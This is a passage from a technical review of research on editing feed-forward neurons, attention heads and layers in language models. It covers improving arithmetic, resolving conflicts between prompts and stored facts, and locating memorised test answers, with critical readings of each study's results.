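1. **Find where a solution goes wrong.** For each problem, the researchers collect one right and one wrong solution, one by always taking the most likely token and the other by random sampling. They feed the sampled solution back to the model one token at a time, and each time let the model finish by taking the most likely tokens. The first token that changes whether the final answer is right is the turning point. In one example, after "6 girls were absent, but", the right solution continued with "the" and the wrong one with "no".
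2. **Find the parts that favour the right token.** Each feed-forward neuron, and each attention head's query, key and value matrix, gets a number $m$ between 0 and 1. Its output $h$ becomes $(1+m)h$, so $m=1$ doubles it. An optimiser then adjusts these numbers to minimise
$$-(z_{right} - z_{wrong}) + \lambda \sum m$$
where $z$ is the logit of each token at the turning point and $\lambda$ limits how many parts it selects.
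3. **Update only those parts.** Up to 50 steps of gradient descent increase the same logit difference, and the researchers keep the version with the best validation accuracy.

Despite its name, the method amplifies parts of the model only in the second step. The gradient updates in the third step can strengthen a weight, weaken it or reverse its sign, so the final edit is a restricted form of fine-tuning.

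The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, which has 100 templates based on GSM8K and 50 versions of each. The table shows percent accuracy on 2,000 test problems. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains small low-rank matrices added to the existing weights.

| Model | Original | Selected parts updated | All parts updated | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
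| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |

The gains are larger than MathNeuro's and were measured on a test ten times the size. But the training and test problems share templates and differ only in details such as names and numbers, so the models may partly have learned to solve these templates.

Updating only the selected parts made little difference to accuracy, with slightly better results in two models and slightly worse results in the other two. Finding the turning point mattered more. When the researchers instead used the first token at which the two solutions differed, the gains with selected parts fell to between 2.6 and 4.1 points. The choice of training examples therefore seems to explain more of the improvement than the choice of parts.

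Side effects were small. Scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and two groups of MMLU subjects changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 points, and the range was the same whether the researchers updated selected parts or all of them. With the simpler way of finding errors, however, updating all parts lowered Gemma 2 9B's TriviaQA score by four points, while updating selected parts lowered it by only 0.4.

Feed-forward neurons made up 49% of the selected parts in Gemma 2 9B, 53% in OLMo 2 7B, 64% in OLMo 2 13B and 93% in Gemma 2 2B. These shares are misleading because the parts differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 9B, one head's query matrix has $3{,}584 \times 256$, or about 918,000 weights, while a gated feed-forward neuron has $3 \times 3{,}584$, or about 10,800. Feed-forward neurons make up about 1% of the selected weights in that model and at most 13% in any of the four.

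Prakash and colleagues report updating 0.17% to 1.59% of the components, but by the same calculation, these contain roughly 3% to 8% of the models' weights. In Gemma 2 9B, they include about half of all the query matrices. The method therefore mostly edits attention. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) also reports that fine-tuning only 32 of a model's 1,024 attention heads markedly improved its mathematics.

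### Turning neurons up for a single run

Selective Neuron Amplification changes only feed-forward neurons. Akhtar and colleagues compare each neuron's average activation on task prompts with its average on plain sentences, then choose the 3 to 25 neurons with the largest difference in one layer. A hook multiplies those neurons' values as the model runs. The paper gives the multiplier as 1.5 to 3, although the main search covered 1.1 to 2.4.

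The 24,192 experiments cover 2,016 settings on each of just twelve tasks, mostly with GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model. The main finding is that amplification helps most when the right answer starts with a low probability. That probability rose by 27.85% on average on the five tasks where it started below 7%, but rarely by more than 7% on the other seven. The rank correlation between starting probability and improvement was −0.76.

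These are also relative changes. The mathematics tasks started at probabilities between 0.3% and 2.6%. Even the largest gain reported for any task, 70%, would raise 2.6% only to 4.4%, and the model could still give the wrong answer every time.

Part of the correlation comes from measuring relative gains. Raising a token's logit by $\delta$ multiplies its odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^\delta$. If $\delta = 0.25$, a probability of 1% rises to 1.28%, a relative gain of 28%, while a probability of 40% rises to 46%, a relative gain of 15%. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the coding tasks started at 32% to 51% and gained only 3.2% on average.

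A second test used 200 film-review sentences from SST-2. Of the 66 sentences on which the model was least sure, it classified 35% correctly before the edit and up to 94% after. None of the 45 most confident answers changed. The edit used one set of ten neurons for positive sentiment and another for negative, with multipliers of about 12. Akhtar and colleagues don't explain how the method chooses which set to amplify for a given sentence. If it uses the correct label, the result is circular. If it always amplifies the same set, the gain depends on how many of the 66 sentences have that label.

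Amplification can also interfere with other tasks. Multiplying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 lowered the model's poetry score by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying the neurons only on arithmetic prompts would avoid this, but it requires a way to recognise those prompts.

### How feed-forward neurons do arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activation of one model component at a time with its value from another problem and measured how the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

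Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One in layer 24 is most active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a digit or to the remainder after division. When the answer is 158, the neurons whose patterns fit it together give it the highest logit, so no single neuron has to compute it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they deleted the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit that pattern fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%.

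*Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) set 320 neurons in Llama 3 8B, or 0.07% of the total, to zero. Accuracy on addition fell from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. The paper also changed the last digit of the answer to a chosen digit in 81% of cases, for example making the model answer 137 to "120+16=". This is stronger evidence than deletion alone, because it shows that the neurons help determine which answer the model gives.

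Researchers disagree about whether the neurons follow separate rules. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests, from a small, preliminary look at individual neurons, that they may belong to circuits that handle the units, tens and hundreds separately. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that GPT-J represents numbers as points on a helix. In this account, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine the two numbers, and layers 19 to 27 turn the sum into logits. Both accounts give feed-forward layers a central role. Attention is also necessary, though a few heads may be enough. *All for One* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B stayed above 98% accuracy without 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16.

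The same neurons also seem to work across different kinds of prompt. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models. They took problems that Llama 3 8B solved in code or words but not as equations, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from how active the neurons are, not from a missing circuit. But the model had already computed the answer in the successful run, so the copied activations may have contained it. The experiment doesn't show that multiplying the neurons' own activations would correct the errors.

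Nikankin and colleagues' analysis of errors gives some reason to expect amplification to help. Llama 3 8B had enough matching neurons for the problems it got wrong, but they raised the right answer's logit slightly less than on problems it got right. However, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the logits of 158 and 168 equally. If all the logits came from such neurons, multiplying every activation by 1.1 would widen the gaps between answers without changing their order.

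Amplifying the arithmetic neurons can correct an answer when the rest of the model gives a wrong one a narrow lead. Suppose these neurons give the correct answer, 158, a logit of 3.0 and a wrong answer, 168, a logit of 2.0, and the rest of the model adds 1.05 to 168. The model answers 168, by 3.05 to 3.0. Multiplying the neurons' contribution by 1.1 makes it answer 158, by 3.3 to 3.25. However, Nikankin and colleagues suspect that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture rather than adjustments afterwards.

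### Why deletion can't be a general recipe

The rank-reduction studies edited some of the layers that produce arithmetic answers. LASER's best edit to GPT-J on CounterFact discards 99% of the input matrix in layer 27, one of the layers that reportedly turn sums into logits. Sharma and colleagues didn't test arithmetic after that edit, so whether it lowers arithmetic accuracy is unknown.

The number of weights removed is a poor guide to the damage. A model can survive such an edit if other layers do similar work. When Chen and colleagues kept only 2% of the rank of one late output matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points. But when Du and colleagues removed 320 neurons spread over 16 layers of a closely related model, it lost the ability to add.

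Small models show the same contrast more simply. In Chen and colleagues' two-block transformer, removing the second feed-forward layer revealed the right answer. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Its second feed-forward layer computes the answer from the two numbers that attention supplies. Attention and this layer alone got 99.94% of the sums right, so deleting the layer would remove the computation.

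## When the prompt contradicts what the model has stored

Removing a late feed-forward layer should do less harm when the answer is written in the prompt than when the model has to compute it. Prompts that contradict a stored fact test this directly. If feed-forward layers supply stored associations and attention supplies information from the prompt, weakening the feed-forward layers should make a model answer from the prompt instead of the stored fact. The Madrid prompt can't test this because "Spain" also has to come from the model's weights.

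The question matters in practice for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Researchers in this field call an answer "faithful" if it agrees with the prompt, whether or not the prompt is true.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, use the example "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" The prompt supports "Rome" and the model's memory supports "Paris". Here are invented logits for two models that both answer "Paris", by 3.5 to 3.0:

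| Invented logits | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, from attention | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Model A, from late feed-forward layers | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Model B, from attention | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Model B, from late feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Halving the strength of the late feed-forward layers makes model A answer "Rome", which scores 3.0 against 2.25 for "Paris", but has no effect on model B. Model B is possible because attention can copy "Rome" from the prompt and also collect "Paris" from the position of "France", where earlier feed-forward layers have already added facts about the country. Those earlier layers store the fact, so editing the late layers leaves it intact.

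### How ParamMute finds and weakens layers

Huang and colleagues released ParamMute in February 2025. For each feed-forward layer, they measure the fraction of neurons with a positive activation, averaged over the tokens of an answer. They select the layers where the average for unfaithful answers exceeds the average for faithful ones by the most. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they select eight of the 32 layers. The largest gaps usually occur between 60% and 85% of the way through a model, including in a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

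This fraction shows how many neurons are active, but not which answer they support. The labels are a bigger problem. The researchers asked the model each question five times without the passage, took the most common answer, and labelled it unfaithful if it conflicted with the passage. Since the passages are accurate, most "unfaithful" answers are ones the model remembers wrongly. The gap may therefore reflect whether the model knows the answer, and be only weak evidence of whether it ignores a passage.

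A second experiment gives causal evidence. Turning the selected layers down made the unfaithful answers less likely, and turning them up by 25% made them more likely. The appendix gives two conflicting accounts of how the same experiment affected faithful answers. In one, turning the layers down made these answers more likely, and in the other, it made them slightly less likely.

In its main experiments, ParamMute switches off the eight selected layers by multiplying their activations by 0. These layers contain about 1.4 billion weights, or 18% of the model.

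### What the training adds

After suppression, the researchers fine-tune the model with LoRA on about 32,600 questions with passages. For a question $q$, a passage $c$ and a correct answer $y$, they minimise the average of two losses:

$$L_1 = -\ln P(y \mid q, c), \qquad L_2 = \max\big(0,\ \gamma - \ln P(y \mid q, c) + \ln P(y \mid q)\big)$$

The first loss rewards the right answer when the passage is present. The second reaches zero only when the passage makes the right answer at least $e^\gamma$ times as likely as without it. During training $\gamma$ rises from 1 to 5, and $e^5$ is about 148. At $\gamma = 5$, a model that gives the answer a probability of 90% with the passage must give it no more than 0.6% without the passage for the second loss to reach zero. Training can therefore reduce the second loss by making the model worse at recalling the answer.

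The test set, CoFaithfulQA, has about 8,200 questions from six datasets. For each question, the model's usual answer from memory conflicts with an accurate passage, according to both GPT-4o and another language model. Context recall is the percentage of the model's responses that match the passage's answer, and memory recall is the percentage that match its answer from memory.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Context recall | Memory recall |
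|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63.37 | 10.89 |
| Suppression only | 68.57 | 6.32 |
| Training only | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Suppression and training | 69.54 | 6.18 |

Suppression works without any training, which is the best evidence here for the original idea. The share of responses that match neither answer stays near 25%, so the edit seems to have replaced stored answers with the passage's. But the effect is only about five points, and the unedited model already followed the passage in most cases. After training, suppression still lowers memory recall by 0.83 points but adds only 0.07 points of context recall, far less than the sampling error of about half a point.

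The reported gain is much larger on ConFiQA, a benchmark whose passages contain deliberately altered facts, where average context recall rises from 15.2% to 69.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning without suppression reaches 67.1%, and fine-tuning on a mixture of true and altered facts reaches 71.0%. Part of the gain probably comes from answer format, since on the hardest part of ConFiQA, 82% of the unedited model's responses matched neither the passage nor the answer the model had stored.

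### Attention layers, whole blocks and other depths

Huang and colleagues also switched off other parts of the model. Every version in this table went through the training step as well.

| Part switched off | Context recall | Memory recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Selected feed-forward layers | 69.54 | 6.18 |
| Attention layers in the same blocks | 68.35 | 6.81 |
| Whole blocks | 62.52 | 6.03 |
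| Early feed-forward layers | 62.29 | 7.15 |
| Middle feed-forward layers | 67.11 | 6.85 |
| Random feed-forward layers | 67.65 | 7.20 |

The table only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that feed-forward layers play a more central role than other components in recalling stored knowledge. Memory recall is between 6.0% and 7.2% in every row, including the first, so training accounts for most of the result. The selected feed-forward layers beat the attention layers by only 1.2 points of context recall and 0.6 of memory recall. The comparison also favours feed-forward layers, because the researchers chose the blocks by feed-forward activity and the attention layers in them have only about a quarter as many weights.

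The results for early layers and whole blocks mainly show that some edits damage the model's ability to use a passage. Switching off more of the selected layers eventually does the same, and context recall drops sharply at ten layers. Repeating the comparison without the training step would show much more clearly which components favour the stored answer.

### Feed-forward neurons that favour the prompt

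An earlier method took the opposite approach and strengthened feed-forward neurons. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, looked for neurons that help a model use its context. Let $v_q$ be a neuron's activation when the model receives only the question, $v_{cq}$ its activation when the context comes first, and $P(v)$ the probability of the context's answer when the neuron has value $v$. The neuron's score is

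$$A = (v_{cq} - v_q)\int_0^1 P'\big(v_q + t\,(v_{cq} - v_q)\big)\,dt$$

If only this neuron's activation changes, the integral equals $P(v_{cq}) - P(v_q)$. For example, if the context raises the activation from 0.2 to 1.0, and that change alone raises the probability of the context's answer from 10% to 14%, the neuron scores 0.04. Unlike Ali and colleagues' pruning score, this score measures the neuron's response to the context.

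For each example, the method takes up to 20 of the highest-scoring neurons. It then selects the neurons that appear most often across examples and multiplies their weights by a fixed number. A search on half of the data sets the number of neurons (1 to 16) and the multiplier (2 to 20), and the other half is used for testing.

In the main test, MemoTrap, the model must complete a well-known saying with an unusual ending. For example, it must write a quote that begins "Long absent, soon" and ends in "returned" instead of the usual "forgotten". The table shows percentages before and after the edit.

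| Model | Requested ending | Usual ending |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 23.24 → 24.73 | 35.82 → 30.28 |
| Amber 7B | 24.95 → 41.15 | 48.40 → 31.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.52 → 56.08 | 50.96 → 18.55 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.08 → 52.24 | 46.70 → 14.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.26 → 47.76 | 53.30 → 20.68 |

Strengthening at most 16 neurons that the method identified produced large changes, while strengthening the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Most of the identified neurons are in the top layers, so late feed-forward layers also contain neurons that favour the prompt over a memorised phrase. However, the test mostly requires copying one word, so neurons that promote copying would be enough to explain the result.

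The gains were less consistent on multiple-choice questions, where ChatGPT had written explanations supporting wrong options. On one set, the edit raised agreement with the explanation from 55.0% to 76.1% in Llama 2 7B Chat, but only from 57.4% to 57.9% in Llama 3 8B Instruct. For Llama 3, rephrasing the question to ask for someone's opinion raised agreement more than the edit did, to 73.8%.

*SPARK*, a later study partly by the ParamMute team (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested IRCAN on six question-answering datasets with retrieved passages. IRCAN lowered the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 56.0 to 45.1 in Qwen3-1.7B and from 75.1 to 74.1 in Qwen3-8B. IRCAN's success on sayings didn't carry over to this more practical task.

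### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues trace the conflict to attention. They took questions about capitals that GPT-2 XL and GPT-J could answer from memory and put a false statement before each. They then erased what the attention or feed-forward layers added at one part of the prompt, such as the country's name, in several neighbouring blocks at a time.

Erasing early feed-forward output strongly affected the probability of the model's answer, as did erasing middle and late attention output at the last token. Erasing late feed-forward output had little or no effect. These results resemble those of model B in the invented example.

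The researchers traced the source of each answer by stopping the last token from attending to particular words. When GPT-2 XL answered with the stored capital, blocking attention to the false capital made that answer more likely, and blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement made it less likely. The model apparently retrieved the stored capital from the country's position and the false capital from its own position.

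Different attention heads seem to do these two jobs. The researchers call them memory heads and context heads, and removed one kind or the other. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the stored capital or the false one.

| Model | Stored capital, after removing context heads | False capital, after removing memory heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 → 97.9 | 40.8 → 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 → 93.3 | 62.5 → 99.3 |
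| Llama 2 7B | 46.3 → 98.1 | 53.7 → 97.4 |

The heads selected using data on capitals also influenced answers about languages, countries and continents, though often less strongly. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how removing the heads affects the model's other abilities.

Later work suggests that heads don't divide cleanly into two kinds. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) argues that the same component can contribute to both answers, which limits what removing it can achieve.

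### Entropy neurons

A few feed-forward neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, may also limit copying from the prompt. They write mostly in directions that the final unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. Their output still affects the rescaling before that matrix, so they can make the model more or less confident while largely preserving the ranking of possible tokens.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested entropy neurons with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The answer "Italy" follows the context, "France" comes from the model's memory, and any other answer counts as neither. They replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average value and compared the results with those from doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons. They conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context.

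The effect is real but tiny, with between 0.1% and 1.0% of answers changing category, depending on the model. In Llama 3 8B, 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither source switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. But only 0.5% of the answers from memory switched to the context's answer, fewer than the 0.9% for random neurons. The neurons therefore have little effect on whether that model chooses memory over the prompt. If they mainly change confidence, we would expect them to change an answer only when two tokens are almost equally likely.

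### Why the studies disagree

Jin and colleagues report changes in the probability of the original answer, while ParamMute counts changed answers. A small shift in probability can change the answer when the top two candidates are close, so a weak average effect in the late feed-forward layers is compatible with a five-point change in recall.

The edits also differ in size and position. Jin and colleagues erased the output of about five of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers in one part of the prompt. ParamMute switches off eight of Llama 3 8B's 32 feed-forward layers at every position, including the question, the passage and each word of the answer. If several layers can supply the same fact, as Hochman and colleagues found, removing a few may have no effect even if removing eight does.

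Attention may also weaken feed-forward recall in an unedited model. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models that accept text and images a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then asked about that subject by name or by picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave its stored answer in 2% of cases if the question named the building and in 83% if it used a picture.

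The researchers removed feed-forward output at the name or picture, five layers at a time. This shifted answers about pictures strongly towards the false statement but had much less effect on answers about names. They then stopped the name's tokens from attending to the statement, and the stored answer became much more likely. Restoring the feed-forward output from the normal run largely cancelled this change. So the feed-forward layers could recall the fact, but attention to the statement had stopped them. A picture takes more layers to identify, which apparently leaves too few layers for the statement to suppress recall in the same way.

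A weak effect after removing a feed-forward layer therefore doesn't show that the layer lacks the fact. A successful edit is also weak evidence of where the conflict arises, because *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) lists several other ways to control which answer the model gives, including through a single direction in one layer's vectors. Testing both kinds of edit on the same model and prompts, with separate edits at the subject and at the last token, would settle more than comparing more studies.

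### The cost of trusting the prompt

These edits can have the side effect of making a model repeat false information from its prompt. ConFiQA measures this because its passages are false. On its simplest questions, the unedited Llama 3 8B gives the passage's false answer 26% of the time, compared with 81% for ParamMute. IRCAN's multiple-choice results show the same side effect. As Llama 2 7B Chat became more likely to accept ChatGPT's misleading explanations, the share of questions it answered correctly by the original key fell from 45.0% to 23.9%.

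Unedited models are easy to mislead. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six models chose the answer suggested by a false passage on 75% of the questions they answered correctly without it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports similar behaviour in three small models. After the models read a misleading passage, 59.6% of their answers repeated the planted name and only 4.3% gave the right answer from memory. Greater capability doesn't reliably help. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 13.56% on a test of resistance to misleading examples.

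The other drawback appears when the prompt contains no passage. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with ParamMute on three tests of this kind. They trained ParamMute with the selected layers off, then tested it with those layers set to different strengths. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | ParamMute, layers off | Layers at half strength | Layers at full strength |
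|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.06 | 9.93 | 54.36 | 63.70 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 29.24 | 27.90 | 28.79 | 30.58 |
| CoQA, conversational questions | 50.92 | 45.55 | 52.32 | 57.50 |

They interpret the average loss as evidence that the method suppresses stored knowledge. This is plausible for CoQA but less so for GSM8K, whose problems already state the quantities they involve. On GSM8K, the model seems to have lost some of its ability to work with those quantities, which fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that feed-forward layers in the second half of a model produce arithmetic answers. The GPQA result is weak evidence, because random guessing would score 25% on its four-option questions.

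IRCAN can also make a model worse at arithmetic, even though it strengthens neurons. GSM8K accuracy fell from 50.7% to 36.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 23.1% to 12.4% in Llama 2 13B, but it hardly changed in most of the other models. Shi and colleagues nevertheless write that the method rarely affects general ability.

Restoring the layers to full strength recovers GSM8K accuracy, so a system could suppress them only when it has a passage it trusts. *SPARK* tries to learn when to do this. It multiplies the output of each feed-forward layer by

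$$\alpha = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the vector entering the layer and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. The multiplier starts at 1 and can go down towards 0 or up towards 2 for each token. About half of the training examples reward the model for following a correct passage, and the rest reward it for keeping a correct stored answer despite a misleading one.

On three datasets, this raised the average F1 score from 59.9 to 69.1 in Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 78.3 to 79.2 in Qwen3-8B. More than half of the smaller model's gain remained when Li, Huang and colleagues rewarded only the format of the response. When they instead learned one fixed multiplier per layer, the gain was 0.2 points in the smaller model and almost zero in the larger one. This is unsurprising, since a fixed multiplier stays the same whether a passage is correct or misleading.

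## Where the shortcuts are: layer type, depth and direction

Switching off eight feed-forward layers made Llama 3 8B give stored answers less often, but this doesn't show that those layers stored the answers. If an edit improves a score, the edited part influenced the errors. It might contain the shortcut, pass on a signal from another layer, or just change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities ranks higher.

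Suppose an early layer detects "in" and adds 1 to the residual stream along a certain direction. A late layer triples whatever it receives along that direction and adds the result to the logit of "the". The late layer contains nothing about "in", and would respond in the same way to any other word that produced the same signal. But deleting either layer lowers the logit of "the" by 3, so someone who tested only the late layer might conclude that it stores the association with "in".

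### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers often assume that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They used Meng and colleagues' noise-and-restore test to measure how strongly the feed-forward output around each layer contributed to the right answer. They then inserted a false answer by changing the feed-forward output matrix at one layer, and compared how well the edit worked with the contribution measured at that layer.

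In layer 6, the usual choice for such edits in GPT-J, the correlation between signal strength and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the signal was stronger. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that the edit worked in almost every layer, which left little variation in its success for the fact's location to explain. In eight of the nine layers tested, it achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability. Because the same edit succeeds in so many layers, its success in any one of them is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

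Deletion is somewhat better evidence of location than insertion. A new association can override a fact stored elsewhere, whereas a deletion can have an effect only if the deleted part was contributing something. However, Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, amplifying them and two other variants, and location was clearly related to success in only one, where they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing a layer by the fact's location.

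### Bigrams in the first feed-forward layer

LASER's best edits to GPT-J and Llama 2 are mostly in later layers, which might suggest that those layers store habits such as predicting "the" after "in". *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) reports a different pattern. Chang and Bergen looked for a small set of weights that can predict the next token from the current one when every other weight in the attention and feed-forward layers is zero. They multiplied each weight in these layers by a trainable number between 0 and 1. Training pushed these numbers towards 0 or 1, rewarded agreement with real bigram statistics and penalised every weight kept.

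In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights had per-token losses that correlated at 0.96 with those of a true bigram model, compared with 0.63 for the full model. About 10 million weights gave nearly the best result at every model size tested, up to a billion parameters. The first feed-forward layer held more of the subnetwork's weights than any other layer. At the end of Pythia-1B's training, 82% of the subnetwork's weights were in feed-forward layers and 18% were in attention layers.

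Deleting these weights from the full model badly damaged its predictions, while deleting the same number of random weights from the same places had almost no effect. The damaged model produced text that repeated a single frequent token. This suggests that a general preference for frequent words can remain after the bigrams are lost. In most of the editing studies, we can't tell whether the edits weakened the bigrams or this general preference.

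The location of these weights is less certain than the size of the set. The full model may not get its bigrams from the weights that can produce them on their own. The search also favoured the first feed-forward layer in an untrained model with random weights, so the result may partly reflect the architecture or the search method. Chang and Bergen suggest that early layers may receive larger gradients.

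If the result is right, it can still be consistent with LASER's late-layer edits. LASER searches for edits that raise accuracy, which depends on both the errors an edit corrects and the right answers it breaks. Suppose that removing part of an early layer would correct 30 answers in 100 but break 40, while removing part of a late layer would correct 12 and break 1. The search would select the late layer, even though the early one causes more of the errors. LASER may therefore show where a shortcut can be removed without breaking many right answers, rather than where the shortcut is strongest. This fits the GPT-J results, in which removing components from early layers increased the loss.

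One could test this by switching off the bigram weights in the first layer at the last token only, then measuring how much the late layer still adds to the logit of "the". If its contribution disappears, the late layer was mostly passing on a prediction made earlier.

### Blocks that mathematics depends on

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, measured how models perform with one block disabled. They set all the block's attention and feed-forward weights to zero, restoring each block before disabling the next. They tested four versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's solutions, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each version answered 1,000 problems from GSM8K, 500 harder mathematics problems, and 1,000 factual questions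 from TriviaQA.

Removing certain blocks cut math accuracy by 60% to 80%. The critical blocks were number 23 in Qwen, more than four-fifths of the way up, and numbers 15 and 18 in Llama, near the middle. On TriviaQA, the largest drops from removing a single block were 10% to 30%. The critical blocks were the same in all four versions of each model, so post-training apparently didn't move them.

Answer length may partly explain the contrast with TriviaQA. If damage leaves each step with an 80% chance of being right, a one-step answer loses 20% of its accuracy, while a five-step solution loses 67%. Facts may also be easier to recover because, as Hochman and colleagues found, a model can often recall the same fact through several sets of layers. But neither explains why mathematics depends so strongly on only a few blocks.

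The published examples suggest that these blocks may matter for calculation rather than for planning a solution. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model has to find how long she needs to read 120 pages. Without block 23, Qwen correctly set up 120/0.4 but got 2,400 instead of 300. Without block 15, Llama correctly set up 20/8 but got 4 instead of 2.5. Two examples are weak evidence, but they agree with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that feed-forward layers in the second half of a model produce arithmetic answers.

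Nepal and colleagues also removed attention and the feed-forward layer separately from individual blocks in the instruction-tuned models. In Llama's block 18, removing the feed-forward layer did about as much damage as removing the whole block, and removing attention did little. In Llama's block 15 and Qwen's block 23, both parts contributed to the damage. Removing one feed-forward layer near the bottom of each model made the model fail completely, which is another reason a search for edits that improve accuracy rarely chooses early layers.

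For GSM8K, Chen and colleagues edited layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, well above both of that model's critical blocks. This could explain why such a severe edit changed accuracy so little.

### Memorised answers

Unlike the short, general habits discussed so far, a memorised test answer is a shortcut that depends on recognising a whole question. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. Earlier researchers had trained this model by reinforcement learning, which normally rewards correct answers, and found that its score on MATH-500 rose sharply even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. A likely explanation is that the model had seen the test questions in its original training data, and that the new training made it more likely to recall the answers.

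To find out which layers were responsible, the researchers copied internal values from the retrained model into the original one. Copying feed-forward values recovered more accuracy than copying attention values. The same was true in a smaller model of the same family, with summary scores of 0.079 for feed-forward values and 0.050 for attention values. The researchers then replaced some of the retrained model's feed-forward weights with the original model's and tested it on questions that showed signs of memorisation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

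| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spurious training | 78 | 50 |
| After the spurious training | 98 | 88 |
| After, with layers 18 to 20 restored | 86 | 72 |
| After, with layers 21 and 22 restored | 92 | 78 |

Restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. But keeping the new weights only in those layers gave a MinervaMath score of 42%, lower than before training. Yan and colleagues conclude that these layers trigger the recall of memorised answers but don't store all of them. The first row of the table is puzzling, because they describe the memorised questions as ones the original model got wrong, yet in that row it answers most of the MATH-500 ones correctly.

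The restoration tests changed only feed-forward weights, so they don't compare feed-forward layers with attention layers. The copying experiment does, but a feed-forward layer's values also depend on the output of earlier attention layers. The evidence suggests that feed-forward layers contribute more to this shortcut, but it doesn't rule out a role for attention.

The researchers also scaled ten neurons in layer 18, chosen partly because they promote the tokens of the correct answer. On datasets with memorised questions, turning these neurons up raised accuracy by 4.4% and turning them down lowered it by 3.8%. Scaling had no consistent effect on a dataset without leaked questions. Strengthening a shortcut therefore raised scores on the memorised datasets, which is a problem for studies that treat a higher score as a sign that an edit removed a shortcut, as Ali and colleagues do for their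 pruned neurons. If a model has memorised the test, a higher score could instead mean that it relies more on shortcuts.

### Teaching theorems to feed-forward layers

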